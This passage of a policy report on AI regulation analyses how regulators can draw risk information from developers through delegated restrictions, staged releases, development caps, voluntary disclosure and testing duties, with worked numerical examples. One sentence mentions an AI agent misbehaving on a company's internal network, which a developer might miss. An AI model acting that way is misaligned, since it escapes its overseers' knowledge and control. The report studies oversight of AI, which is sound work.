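| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Commitment still helps the regulator at a bias of 0.25, where cheap talk no longer conveys any information. At a bias of 0.5, the minimum is so high that no developer wants to exceed it, so the regulator learns nothing.

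The rule is this simple partly because the bias is the same at every risk level. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano showed in 1991 that a continuous range of restrictions is still best if the bias changes only a little with the risk. If it changes a lot, the regulator should offer just two restrictions. Alonso and Matouschek find more generally that a range is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

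Delegation relies on the developer's own reluctance to take risks. In variant B the developer has none, so it picks the lightest restriction on the list whatever its risk. The regulator does best by setting that restriction at 0.5, and the expected loss stays at 0.083. Commitment doesn't help with the choice between allowing and banning a system either. A developer that would run risks of up to 0.7 releases the same systems under delegation as it would have called "safe" in conversation, and one that would run risks of up to 0.9 is still too reckless for the regulator to let it choose.

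### A small release before a large one

One way around this is for the regulator not to ask the developer anything. In the May 2026 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues model a developer that can release its system to some households in a first period and to any number in a second. The more people use the system in the first period, the more likely the trial is to show how harmful it is. Everyone sees the results, and the regulator can then order the developer to withdraw the system. Developers are at least as optimistic as society, and the most optimistic believe their system does no harm, but the regulator can't tell how optimistic a particular developer is.

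The best policy is a cap on the number of users in each period. If the expected harm is low enough for society to gain from an immediate release, the regulator sets no cap. Otherwise it limits the first period to a trial of the size society would choose, then uses the results to decide whether to approve the system for everyone or have it withdrawn.

A simplified example shows how large the trial should be. Suppose a good system gives society a benefit of 1 per user and a bad one a loss of 3, both are equally likely, and both periods count equally. Releasing the system to everyone at once loses 1 per user on average. Suppose also that the chance of learning the truth is the square root of the share of the population in the trial. A trial with share s has an expected loss of s and an expected benefit of 0.5 × √s, because half of the systems are good and everyone can use a good system in the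 second period if the trial reveals it. The best share is 1/16, which gives a one-in-four chance of learning the truth. If the loss from a bad system is 5 instead of 3, the expected loss per user doubles and the best share shrinks to 1/64.

The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs because every developer wants a larger trial than is best for society. A developer bears only part of the harm and may underestimate that part. Each developer therefore runs a trial exactly as large as the cap allows, whatever it believes.

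This policy involves no payments between the developer and the regulator, and it works even if the developer could not pay for the damage it might do. It also doesn't require the regulator to commit in advance, because the regulator chooses each period's cap when that period begins. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that people used to find it implausible that a company would hold back a release to learn about the risks to society. They now point to Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

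The policy depends on the regulator being able to undo a release. If it can't, a trial has no value and the regulator has to allow or forbid the system immediately. This seems to be the case for a model that anyone can download and keep. The policy also depends on the trial's results being public, but in practice the developer usually runs the trial and sees the logs first.

More importantly for disclosure, the trial produces information that neither side had, and Guerreiro and colleagues say explicitly that it is not a way to find out what developers know. If a developer has not disclosed a bad test result, the regulator learns of the problem only if the trial happens to reveal it.

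### A hard limit on development

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend their hard limit for a more difficult case, in which nobody can undo development and the developer learns about the technology in private. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and developing more of it increases the benefit or the harm. The developer is more willing to take risks than the regulator, for example because other people bear part of the harm. It always knows at least as much as the regulator, and it may get clear proof early or only faint hints.

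In the November 2025 version, the regulator sets the limit where it would stop if it ran the development itself with only its own information. It then loosens or tightens the limit as it learns more.

Suppose the regulator would continue only if it were at least 75% sure that the technology was beneficial, while the developer needs to be only 60% sure. A developer that stops before the limit must be less than 60% sure, so a regulator with the same information would have stopped too. If the developer continues to the limit, the outcome is the same as if the regulator had acted on its own. The developer's private knowledge can therefore only improve the result. No other policy can guarantee more, since the developer may know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

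The limit also stops some developers that should continue. A developer that is 90% sure when it reaches the limit has information that would persuade the regulator, but a developer that is 65% sure also wants to continue and would make the same claim.

Without a hard limit, even weak good news, such as another month without a disaster, can lead a developer too far, so some learning can be worse than none. A small difference in attitudes to risk can be enough for a disaster. Koh and Sanguanmoo give an example in which the technology makes consumption grow or shrink exponentially and the regulator has a risk aversion of 2 on a standard scale. As the technology's maximum size increases, the regulator's worst-case payoff levels off at about −3 if the developer's risk aversion is 1.6, but falls without limit if the developer's risk aversion is 1.4.

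Koh and Sanguanmoo let the regulator use taxes and subsidies, but the best policy in their model involves no payments. A subsidy for going further would be harmful because it would give the developer a reason to ignore bad news.

They also show that asking the developer for reports cannot improve the guarantee. The guarantee concerns the worst case, in which the developer has nothing to report. A regulator that cared about the average result and knew the developer's bias could gain from the developer's knowledge, as in variant A. The two solutions are also similar. If the regulator learns nothing along the way, its limit stays fixed, and letting the developer choose freely below a fixed limit is a form of delegation. The minimum restriction of 0.1 in variant A could equally be described as a maximum release of 0.9.

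The hard limit also has an advantage over other policies with the same guarantee, because the regulator doesn't have to promise to keep it. If a developer stops early in the hope of getting better terms, the regulator concludes that it would have stopped there too, and offers nothing. If the developer reaches the limit and asks for more, the regulator can't rule out that the developer is only 65% sure. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when development proceeds in a finite number of steps, no other robust policy has this property. But their test for robustness is weak, because it requires only that no alternative be at least as good in every possible case and better in some. A regulator that had come to trust a particular developer might still want to raise the limit.

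*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends the result to the case where people also learn about a technology simply by waiting, as when a side effect takes years to appear. The regulator then gets the best guarantee by capping how fast the developer may scale up. A developer that scales up more slowly than the cap allows keeps the option of staying small if bad news arrives, and the regulator benefits from that caution too. The result also holds if safety research can make a harmful technology beneficial over time, but the regulator must then account for the value of the extra time when setting the cap.

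### Menus that sort developers

With a cap, the regulator learns what a developer knows only when the developer chooses to stay below it. To learn more from developers that always want less restriction, the regulator can tie the restriction to a test whose result depends on the actual risk, and let the developer decide whether to take the test.

Suppose that in variant B a safe system passes a certain test 90% of the time and a dangerous one 30% of the time. The regulator lets every developer choose between accepting a restriction of 0.5 without testing and taking the test, which leads to a restriction of 0.2 if the system passes and a full ban if it fails. For a safe system, the average restriction from taking the test is 0.28, so the developer takes it. For a dangerous one, the average is 0.76, so the developer accepts 0.5. Any developer that expects to pass more than 62.5% of the time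 takes the test, so the regulator learns something from the choice before seeing a result.

Singh and colleagues apply the same logic with money, in a scheme of entry fees and licences. In one experiment, image classifiers had to tell land birds from waterbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water, so a model can learn to rely on the background. With an entry fee of 15 and revenue capped at 250, a model that relied on the background never earned back its fee, while one trained to handle the unusual pictures reached the cap.

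The ratio of the fee to the value of a licence determines how strict the test has to be. If a licence pays 250 for a pass and nothing for a failure, a fee of 15 keeps out only providers that expect to pass less than 6% of the time. With a fee of $1 million and a market worth $10 billion, the test would have to pass no more than one in 10,000 non-compliant systems. The arithmetic is similar without money, because what a developer loses by failing must be large enough relative to what it gains by passing. If the regulator threatened only a slightly tighter restriction for failing, every developer would take the test.

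Singh and colleagues also simulated the mixing loophole, using a provider that chose at random among three forbidden patterns of behaviour. A regulator that checked for each pattern separately licensed the provider, but one that also forbade mixtures of them did not.

### What can stand in for money?

Regulators can offer developers rewards other than money, such as faster review, lighter oversight, protection from penalties, and information. Unlike a payment, which only moves money from one party to another, these rewards usually use something up.

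Faster review is the closest substitute. In variant A, a wait that hurts the developer as much as the fee of 0.2 × (1 − m) on a report of m would also bring the regulator's loss down to zero. But the lost time, worth an average of 0.1 per system, benefits nobody. The developer's expected loss would be 0.11, against 0.003 under delegation, so a regulator that gives the developer's losses even a tenth of the weight of its own should prefer delegation. The developer that truthfully reports a harmless system would also have to wait longest, while the one that reports the highest risk would have the shortest wait. A fast lane for systems that their developers describe as safe would be much easier to defend in public, but it would reward developers for understating the risk.

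Lighter oversight may appeal most to the developers with the most to hide. The main experience with it comes from regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under relaxed rules with guidance from the regulator. Britain's financial regulator started the first about a decade ago. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, concludes that the available evidence shows benefits for the participating companies, but that none of it shows how sandboxes have affected regulation more broadly. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite an estimate that the British scheme helped financial technology companies raise 15% more capital. They also cite Allen's observation that regulators became cheerleaders for the companies they had selected, and interpret this as the kind of hidden subsidy they use their model to warn against.

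There is even less experience with AI sandboxes. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the EU institutions provisionally agreed to give member states another year, until August 2027, to set up the AI sandboxes that EU law requires. Only one of the 27 had a working sandbox at the time.

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish a developer for what it reports. It is worth most to developers with something to confess, so it encourages them to report. When developers act together, the regulator can instead offer leniency only to the first to come forward. Under either promise, the penalty loses some of its power to deter the behaviour being reported. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, analyse a related trade-off in a model with fines. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans any product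 whose harm is unknown, which gives the firm a reason to show how harmful its product is. But if the fine for a known harm takes the whole profit, the firm gains nothing by showing it. With a profit of 100 and a fine limited to 60, a firm that proves its product's harm is tolerable keeps 40, while a firm that stays silent has its product banned and gets nothing.

The regulator could also reward reports with information, for instance about attacks on other companies. Bonatti, Dahleh and Horel (2026), in *Information Design with Elicitation and Strategic Coordination*, show how little this can achieve in one setting. Several companies compete, each knows something private about itself, and an intermediary knows the state of the market they share. If the intermediary can't use payments, it can pass on only information about the shared market. If its advice to one company depended on another's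 report, companies would misreport to influence their rivals. A regulator in that position could still warn everybody about a common threat, but it could not use the warnings to obtain honest reports. The result relies on specific assumptions about how the companies compete, and on private information that concerns only the company itself. Reports about a danger that all developers face might be easier to obtain this way. Sharing information also carries a risk, because telling developers what the regulator has noticed reveals what it has missed.

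### Can the regulator keep its promise?

One objection is that a regulator will break its promise as soon as a report alarms it. If a developer in variant A chooses a restriction of 0.8, the regulator learns that the risk is 0.9 and that it has promised to restrict the system too little. If something then went wrong, officials would have to explain why they kept the agreement despite knowing about the danger. Developers that expect the regulator to break its promise will go back to vague answers.

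Under the menu with the test, the regulator is tempted to break its commitments in two cases. Only developers with safe systems take the test, so any system that fails is safe and was unlucky, but the regulator has to ban it. A developer that declines the test reveals that its system is dangerous, but the regulator has promised it a restriction of only 0.5.

If the regulator makes an exception for emergencies, it loses the reports that matter most. Suppose it keeps its promise for restrictions up to 0.7, and does whatever it thinks best if a developer asks for more. Developers with risks between 0.8 and 0.93 will then ask for exactly 0.7. Only those above 0.93 prefer to let the regulator decide, and they get a restriction of 0.97. The expected loss rises only from 0.0087 to 0.0106, which is still about a third of the loss under cheap talk. But the regulator can no longer distinguish a risk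 of 0.8 from one of 0.93. Its promise at 0.7 also becomes harder to keep, because the developers that choose 0.7 now have an average risk of 0.87, and the regulator would gain nearly three times as much as before by overriding them.

Repeated dealings can make a promise credible. In *Relational delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) derive the best arrangement for a decision maker with any given amount of commitment power, then model that power as the result of an infinitely repeated relationship. When the bias is small, the best arrangement is still to allow free choice up to a threshold.

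In variant A, the regulator gains 0.01 by breaking its promise once. If developers respond by giving only the two vague answers from then on, it loses 0.022 on every later release. With each release counting 90% as much as the one before, those losses add up to 0.2, so the regulator should keep its promise unless the present release matters about twenty times as much as an ordinary one. Broken promises are also easier to detect than lies about risk, because the developer knows at once which restriction it was promised and which one it got. This incentive has the same weakness as the developer's concern for its reputation. A report of a possible catastrophe could easily matter more than twenty ordinary releases, and an official who expects to leave office next year may not give later releases much weight.

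A legislature could instead limit what the regulator can do. Figueroa and colleagues consider limits on the regulator's budget for investigations, on the fines it may impose and on its power to ban a product without proof of harm. They find that if the limits lead the regulator to make efficient decisions once a product is on the market, the firm has no reason to look for harms and reveal them beforehand. To give the firm a reason, the law has to make the regulator act inefficiently later, for example by letting it ban products without proof even when the expected harm is small. Such a law is harder to break than an official's promise, but it also binds the regulator when a report reveals a danger the legislature never considered.

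## If developers can prove what they know, will they reveal it?

A developer can prove some of what it knows, for example by handing over test logs or an attack that officials can repeat on their own computers. Economists call this verifiable evidence, because the developer can withhold it but not fake it. In variant B, neither cheap talk nor a promise about the restriction alone got the regulator's expected loss below 0.083. Verifiable evidence can reduce that loss to zero without payment or commitment, provided that developers with safe systems have evidence to show.

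### How silence becomes bad news

Suppose every developer in variant B has proof of its exact risk level and can disclose it for free. If none of them does, the regulator restricts every system at 0.5. The developer with a risk of 0 gains the most from disclosing, since its proof would free it from any restriction. Every other developer with a risk below 0.5 also gains something, so all the developers below 0.5 disclose.

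The developers still silent have risks between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75, so the regulator raises the restriction on silence to 0.75. Developers with risks between 0.5 and 0.75 then do better by disclosing, which raises the average risk of the silent group again.

| Round | Risks newly disclosed | Restriction on silence afterwards | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0.5 | 0.083 |
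| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.75 to 0.875 | 0.94 | 0.0002 |
| End | all but the very worst | 1 | 0 |

The process can't stop partway. Whatever restriction the regulator places on silent developers, only those with higher risks than it assumes will stay silent, so their average risk is also higher and the regulator has to tighten the restriction again. These rounds don't have to happen in real time, because a developer that can anticipate them will disclose at once.

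This process is called unravelling, and two 1981 papers explained it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as it likes but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. This reasoning requires no past experience of the seller and works even if the seller is a monopolist. Grossman concludes that a law against lying can be enough, and that also requiring disclosure would add nothing.

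Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for what he calls a persuasion game, such as a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. He argues that evidence, unlike cheap talk, rules out a babbling equilibrium, in which the decision maker ignores whatever it is told, because disregarding precise information that it knows to be true would be unreasonable.

Unravelling also works in variant A, where the developer wants a restriction only 0.1 below the regulator's. If silence led to a restriction of 0.6, only developers with risks between 0.6 and 0.8 would prefer silence. Their average risk is 0.7, so 0.6 would be too low, and the same problem arises at any other figure. The regulator ends up with no loss, compared with 0.0087 under the best promise.

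### What the argument takes for granted

The argument requires that nobody can fake the evidence and that showing it puts no burden on the developer in itself. Every developer must have the evidence, and the regulator must know that they do. Developers with safe systems must be able to prove that they are safe. The regulator must also draw the right conclusion from silence, and it must restrict a system more whenever it thinks the risk is higher.

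That last condition fails if the regulator can only allow or ban. Suppose it accepts risks up to 0.6 and developers want to release their systems whatever the risk. Since the average risk is 0.5, a regulator with no information allows everything. Developers then have no reason to show their evidence, because their systems are already allowed. The regulator gains 0.1 per system on average, compared with 0.18 if it could see the risks.

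The regulator can change this by announcing that it will ban any system that comes without evidence. Developers with risks below 0.6 then disclose. Those that stay silent have an average risk of 0.8, so the regulator would want to ban their systems anyway and can easily keep its word. It does need the legal power to ban, however. The American executive order of June 2026 authorised no mandatory licensing, so release remains the default and the threat of a ban gives developers little reason to prove anything.

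Milgrom acknowledges that his result also assumes, in effect, that the decision maker can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the many pieces of data. The seller then reports the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that everything left out was worse, so it isn't fooled, but it learns less.

A regulator may learn almost nothing from genuine pass-or-fail test results if the developer chooses which ones to show. Suppose a safe model passes any given test 90% of the time and a dangerous one 50% of the time. A developer that runs 20 tests on the dangerous model will have at least three passes to show the regulator more than 99.9% of the time. If the regulator picks three tests itself, the safe model passes all of them 73% of the time and the dangerous one only 12.5% of the time.

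### When there may be nothing to show

The regulator often can't be sure that a developer has evidence. The company may not have run the test, perhaps by choice, or the result may have been unclear. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price but wouldn't help a competitor. In its simplest form, which Smith gives in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, the explanation is that some managers have no information and can't prove it, so managers with bad news can pass for them.

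The running example shows how many developers would hide. Let q be the probability that a developer in variant B holds evidence of its risk, and let s be the restriction on silence. A developer with evidence discloses if its risk is below s. The silent developers then fall into two groups. A share 1 − q of all developers have no evidence, and their average risk is 0.5. A share q(1 − s) have evidence of a risk above s and hide it, and their average risk is (1 + s)/2. The regulator cannot tell the groups apart, so it sets s to their combined average:

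s = [(1 − q) × 0.5 + q(1 − s) × (1 + s)/2] / [(1 − q) + q(1 − s)]

Multiplying out gives qs² − 2s + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is

s = 1 / (1 + √(1 − q)).

If q is 0.8, the cut-off s is 0.69. Developers that can prove their risk is below 0.69 do so, and the others stay silent. If q is 0.5, the cut-off falls to 0.59.

| Chance that a developer has evidence | Cut-off | Evidence holders that stay silent | Regulator's expected loss | Loss if all evidence came out |
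|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 41% | 0.057 | 0.042 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 31% | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 24% | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 9% | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the loss that would remain simply because some developers have no evidence. At q = 0.8, hiding nearly doubles it.

The cut-off is never below 0.5, so developers that can prove they are safer than average always do. The regulator doesn't get the evidence about the most dangerous systems, which is presumably what it most wanted. At q = 0.8, 55% of the silent developers are withholding evidence, and their average risk is 0.85, while the other 45% have no evidence to show. A restriction of 0.69 is too loose for the first group and, on average, too tight for the second.

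Even slight doubt about whether the developer has evidence lowers the cut-off substantially. The regulator has to be almost 99% sure for the cut-off to rise above 0.9. How sure it can be depends on the subject. Smith thinks the model suits drug trials, whose results arrive at times outsiders can't predict, better than earnings forecasts, since a company could hardly know nothing about its own earnings. The same distinction seems to apply to AI. A regulator can be confident that a large developer has run the standard tests on a new model, so a missing result is suspicious. It can be much less sure whether the company has noticed one of its agents misbehaving on an internal network.

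A legal duty to disclose doesn't automatically solve the problem, because enforcing it requires showing that the silent company had the evidence.

### Trade secrets and security

Companies may also stay silent because disclosure can be costly. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of the accounting research, traces this explanation to models from the early 1980s, including one Verrecchia published in 1983. In these models, investors know that every company has information, but disclosing it is costly, most plausibly because competitors can use it. Investors then can't be sure that a silent company has terrible news, because it may have fairly bad news that wasn't worth the cost of revealing.

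Suppose disclosing in variant B is as bad for a developer as 0.1 of extra restriction. A developer then discloses if its risk plus 0.1 is less than the restriction on silent developers. The process now stops when developers with risks up to 0.8 disclose and the regulator restricts the rest at 0.9, their average risk. A developer with risk 0.8 is indifferent, because it bears a total of 0.9 whether it discloses or stays silent. In general, if disclosing is as bad as c of extra restriction, developers with risks up to 1 − 2c disclose, so nobody discloses once c reaches 0.5.

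If disclosure costs every developer the same amount, the cost does little harm to the regulator, whose expected loss is 0.0007 at a cost of 0.1 and 0.010 at a cost of 0.25. Developers suffer more. The regulator always matches the restriction to the average risk, so their average restriction is 0.5 with or without disclosure. Developers therefore gain nothing on average from disclosure but still bear its cost. Smith observes that a company in this position would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose.

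The damage is greater when disclosure harms some developers more than others. Suppose one developer in five would give away a valuable training method by showing its evidence, while the others would lose nothing. The one in five stay silent whatever their risk. They behave exactly like developers without evidence, so the equation for q = 0.8 applies unchanged. The other developers stay silent too if their risk is above 0.69, and the regulator cannot tell them apart from those protecting a training method, even though it knows that every developer has evidence.

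The regulator does worse if the developers that can't disclose are also the safest. If a random tenth of developers can't disclose, the cut-off is 0.76 and the regulator's expected loss is 0.019. If the safest tenth can't, the cut-off falls to 0.65 and the loss rises to 0.050, because silence is then a much weaker sign of high risk. This could happen if a developer had made its system safe with a technique that its rivals would like to copy. According to Smith's notes, a company is happy to reveal good news that discourages its competitors, such as progress on its own technology, but tends to withhold good news that would help them or draw new ones into the market.

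Developers may also keep information about AI secret for security reasons. Proof that a model can break into a particular program may be the working attack itself, and proof that it can help with a biological weapon may be close to a set of instructions. When a company redacts part of a disclosure, as Anthropic did with one incident, outsiders can't tell whether it did so to protect the public or to protect itself.

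Disclosing to the regulator alone, as OpenAI did before it announced GPT-5.6 Sol, reduces the competitive harm, because competitors don't see the evidence. It does less to keep the attack from being stolen, since someone could break into the regulator's files. A regulator with poor security might therefore get less evidence, and it would also have to accept that more developers have innocent reasons for staying silent.

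### Do people treat silence as bad news?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling in a laboratory game. A sender had private information that it could reveal truthfully or withhold, and a receiver had to respond. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, though in theory they should have revealed nearly everything.

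The experimenters also asked the players what they believed. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average, so the senders seem to have understood the game well enough. The problem was that many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their decisions. Regulators may get very little such feedback, because a small chance of disaster that a company has hidden will usually never come to light.

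In variant B, a regulator that infers nothing from silence keeps its restriction on silent developers at 0.5, so unravelling stops after the first round. Developers with risks below 0.5 disclose and the others don't. The regulator's expected loss is 0.042, which is far from zero but half of what it would be without evidence. Gullibility is less dangerous here than in Cai and Wang's experiment on cheap talk, because real evidence still helps a regulator that doesn't account for what developers withhold.

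Developers benefit from officials' naivety. Their average restriction drops from 0.5 to 0.375, and only those with risks above 0.5 gain. A developer has good reason to leave a section of its report empty if it expects officials to read nothing into the omission.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that unravelling is often incomplete outside the laboratory too. When nutrition labels were voluntary, for example, makers of healthier food tended to use them, while makers of unhealthy food often didn't. Compulsory labels made the bad attributes visible and changed what people bought. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled food, they would have learned nothing new from compulsory labels.

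### Danger is easier to prove than safety

The most serious problem for unravelling is that it has to start with the safest developers, who may have no proof to disclose. One recorded cyberattack that officials can repeat is enough to prove that a model can carry one out, but to prove that it can't, a developer would have to show that no prompt, tool or modification would enable it to. OpenAI's browser tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, show only what those testers managed with that amount of effort.

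Even for a single well-defined kind of failure, showing that it is rare takes much more testing than showing that it can happen. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, a tester will need about 1,000 attempts on average to see it, and the log of that one attempt is enough to prove that it can happen. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and for a rate of one in 10,000 it needs about 30,000. Even then, the result applies only to attempts like those in the test. The developer could also report selectively. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, so a developer that ran 20 batches of 3,000 and reported only the best would have a 64% chance of a clean record to show.

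In the extreme case, developers can prove only that a system is dangerous. Developers with safe systems would like to show proof but have none, and those with dangerous systems don't want to show theirs. In variant B everybody therefore stays silent, the regulator sets a restriction of 0.5, and its expected loss is back at 0.083. In variant A, proofs of danger don't make a third answer possible beyond "low" and "high", because they could stop a developer from exaggerating its risk, but developers are tempted to understate it.

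If the regulator assumed the worst whenever a company disclosed nothing, it would ban every system here and quadruple its expected loss. So before it treats silence as evidence of danger, it has to ask what a company with a safe system could have shown.

Reality is less extreme, since some developers can partly prove that their systems are safe. The table compares three versions of variant B that differ only in which developers hold proof of their risk level. In each version, exactly half of all developers hold it.

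| Chance that a developer with risk r has proof | Cut-off | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − r (safe systems are easier to prove) | 0.68 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 for everybody | 0.59 | 0.057 |
| r (safe systems are harder to prove) | 0.52 | 0.078 |

In the last row, half of all developers have evidence, but most of those have risks above the cut-off and don't disclose it, while most of the safe developers have none. The regulator therefore does hardly better than it would with no evidence.

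Erlei and colleagues tested how people cope with one-sided evidence about AI. They recruited 330 people online and asked each to make 30 decisions about whether a picture showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, participants could decide for themselves or leave the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, which economists call lemons, only 15%. Some participants saw an accuracy score for each system. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the lemons, so participants could be sure what kind of system they were looking at only when a low score showed it was a lemon.

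Participants answered ten questions per task and earned 30 coins for each correct answer. The middle columns of the table below follow from the design, and the last column shows what the scores were worth in practice.

| Lemons among ten systems | Chance of a lemon when choosing blindly | Chance when choosing only high scores | Extra coins per task with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 12.5% | 36 |
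| 6 | 60% | 33% | 24 |
| 9 | 90% | 75% | 8 (not statistically significant) |

When most systems were good, the scores helped people avoid lemons. They did not change how often people used AI. When nine systems in ten were lemons, a high score was weak evidence of quality, and participants earned hardly more with scores than without them. Another group in that market could also see the quality of each system's training data, which identified the good system with certainty. They earned 91 coins more per task than people with no information, but they let AI make only 58% of their decisions, which cost them an average of 147 coins over the whole experiment.

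The experimenters decided what participants saw, so the study did not test whether sellers would disclose voluntarily. The results do suggest that a regulator should be less reassured by a passed test when dangerous systems are common, and that people can use even conclusive proof poorly.

Imprecise proof of safety is a much smaller problem than no proof at all. Suppose developers in variant B can prove their exact risk if it is above 0.3, but those below 0.3 can prove only that they are below it. The developers below 0.3 all show the same evidence and get a restriction of 0.15. Those above 0.3 disclose their exact risk to avoid looking worse. The regulator can't tell a very safe system from a fairly safe one, but its expected loss is only 0.002 because it learns the exact risk of every more dangerous system. A test that reliably rules out the worst cases would therefore provide most of the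 benefit of exact proof, even if it could never certify that a system was harmless.

Grossman considers sellers who can't prove their quality at all, such as a doctor who is the best but has no affordable way to convince a patient. His solution is a warranty: the doctor promises to pay if the illness returns, which is cheap for a good doctor and expensive for a bad one. But a warranty is a monetary transfer, and a developer can't credibly offer one against a catastrophe whose damages exceed its assets. The closest non-monetary substitute is for the developer to agree in advance that the regulator will withdraw its system if a specified kind of accident happens. In variant B, a developer with a dangerous system loses more on average from this agreement because it expects more accidents. The agreement works only for accidents that are common enough to tell developers apart and small enough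 to survive.

Unravelling is also more likely on narrower questions, where a developer with a good answer can prove it. A developer can't prove that nobody will ever misuse its model, but it can prove that it ran a particular test, gave outside experts 500 hours with the model, or keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) on machines with a certain kind of protection. A company that has done these things can usually show it easily, so a regulator that asks about them has good reason to take silence as a no.

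## Will a duty to disclose make developers stop looking for risks?

Developers choose which tests to run, although this report has so far treated the evidence they hold about their risks as a matter of luck. A law that makes a developer hand over whatever it finds may therefore discourage it from looking. How strong this effect is depends on why the developer would have tested. A duty to disclose can stop a developer from testing altogether if it tests only to win over the regulator, but one that wants the results for its own purposes may well carry on.

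### A test that costs 0.02

An illustrative developer in variant B has a loss equal to the restriction it gets. At first it knows no more about its risk than the regulator does, but it can run a test that reveals r exactly. Running the test is as bad for it as 0.02 of extra restriction.

Suppose the regulator can see whether the developer has tested. An untested system gets a restriction of 0.5. If the developer tests and has to disclose the result, the restriction equals the risk it finds, which is also 0.5 on average. The test costs 0.02 and doesn't lower the average restriction, so the developer doesn't run it. Removing the duty makes no difference, because a regulator that knows there is a result takes silence as a sign of high risk, so the developer would disclose anyway.

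Now suppose the regulator can't see whether a developer has tested, and there is no duty to disclose. If officials assume that nobody has tested, they restrict silent developers at 0.5. A developer can then test in secret, show the result if its risk is below 0.5 and otherwise say nothing. This lowers its restriction half the time, by 0.25 on average, so a test that costs 0.02 brings an expected gain of 0.125. Every developer therefore tests. Once officials realise this, they infer that silent developers are hiding bad results, so everybody discloses. The regulator's expected loss falls from 0.083 to zero, while the developer's rises from 0.50 to 0.52. Developers would rather not test, but one that didn't couldn't prove it, and officials would assume it was hiding the worst possible result.

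Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* for an informed party with the same preferences as variant B. The decision maker never gains from watching this party gather evidence, because being watched lets the party in effect commit to learning nothing. When it isn't watched, the temptation to test in secret is too strong for it to keep that commitment.

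A duty to disclose removes the temptation to test in secret only if someone can enforce it. Suppose the regulator discovers a hidden result with probability d and then bans the system. As long as silent developers get 0.5, the gain from a secret test is 0.125 × (1 − d)², which falls below 0.02 once d exceeds 60%. Developers therefore keep testing if the duty is rarely enforced, but stop if it is perfectly enforced, because silence then proves that they have no results, and having no results is safe for them. Leaks can have the same effect as enforcement. In *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, Lee finds that a seller may test too little for fear that a whistle-blower will reveal a bad result.

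### Sellers, surveyors and hunches

The concern that a duty to disclose discourages testing comes from research on consumer markets. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) shows that a seller will test and disclose if disclosure is voluntary, but may not if it is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding something, so the seller tests to clear itself. A duty to disclose lets a silent seller plausibly say that it doesn't know its product's quality. The argument only works if buyers can't see whether the seller has tested, and the model also assumes that testing is free.

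A duty to disclose can lead a developer to avoid even a free test. Suppose the regulator can only allow or ban a system and accepts risks up to 0.6. It allows untested systems because their average risk is 0.5. A developer with a duty to disclose has a 40% chance of a ban if it tests and none if it doesn't. Without the duty, it could run the test to help its engineers and keep a bad result private.

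Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that sellers should have to disclose because they otherwise spend too much on information. Suppose a house is worth $300,000 if the ground under it is dry and $200,000 if it is wet, with equal odds. A buyer who knows the ground is dry can add an extension for a net gain of $20,000, so a survey is worth $10,000 on average. If the owner has to disclose the survey, it raises the expected price from $250,000 to $260,000, so the owner commissions it only if it costs less than $10,000, which is efficient. If the owner can hide bad results from buyers who assume there was no survey, the expected price rises to $285,000, and the owner would pay up to $35,000 for information worth $10,000.

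Shavell's case for mandatory disclosure depends on two conditions, according to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017). The owner must know no more than the buyer before the survey, and the owner must have all the bargaining power. An owner with all the bargaining power collects the whole value of the information through the price. But a price that rises with what the owner reports is a transfer, and a developer gets nothing comparable from a regulator. In variant B, the test improves the regulator's decision by 0.083 and is worth nothing to the developer. Shavell's case therefore doesn't carry over to a developer who receives no transfer.

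It carries over much better to variant A, where the developer also wants the restriction to track the risk. Testing and disclosing lower that developer's expected loss from 0.093 to 0.01, so it will pay 0.02 for the test whether or not it has to share the result.

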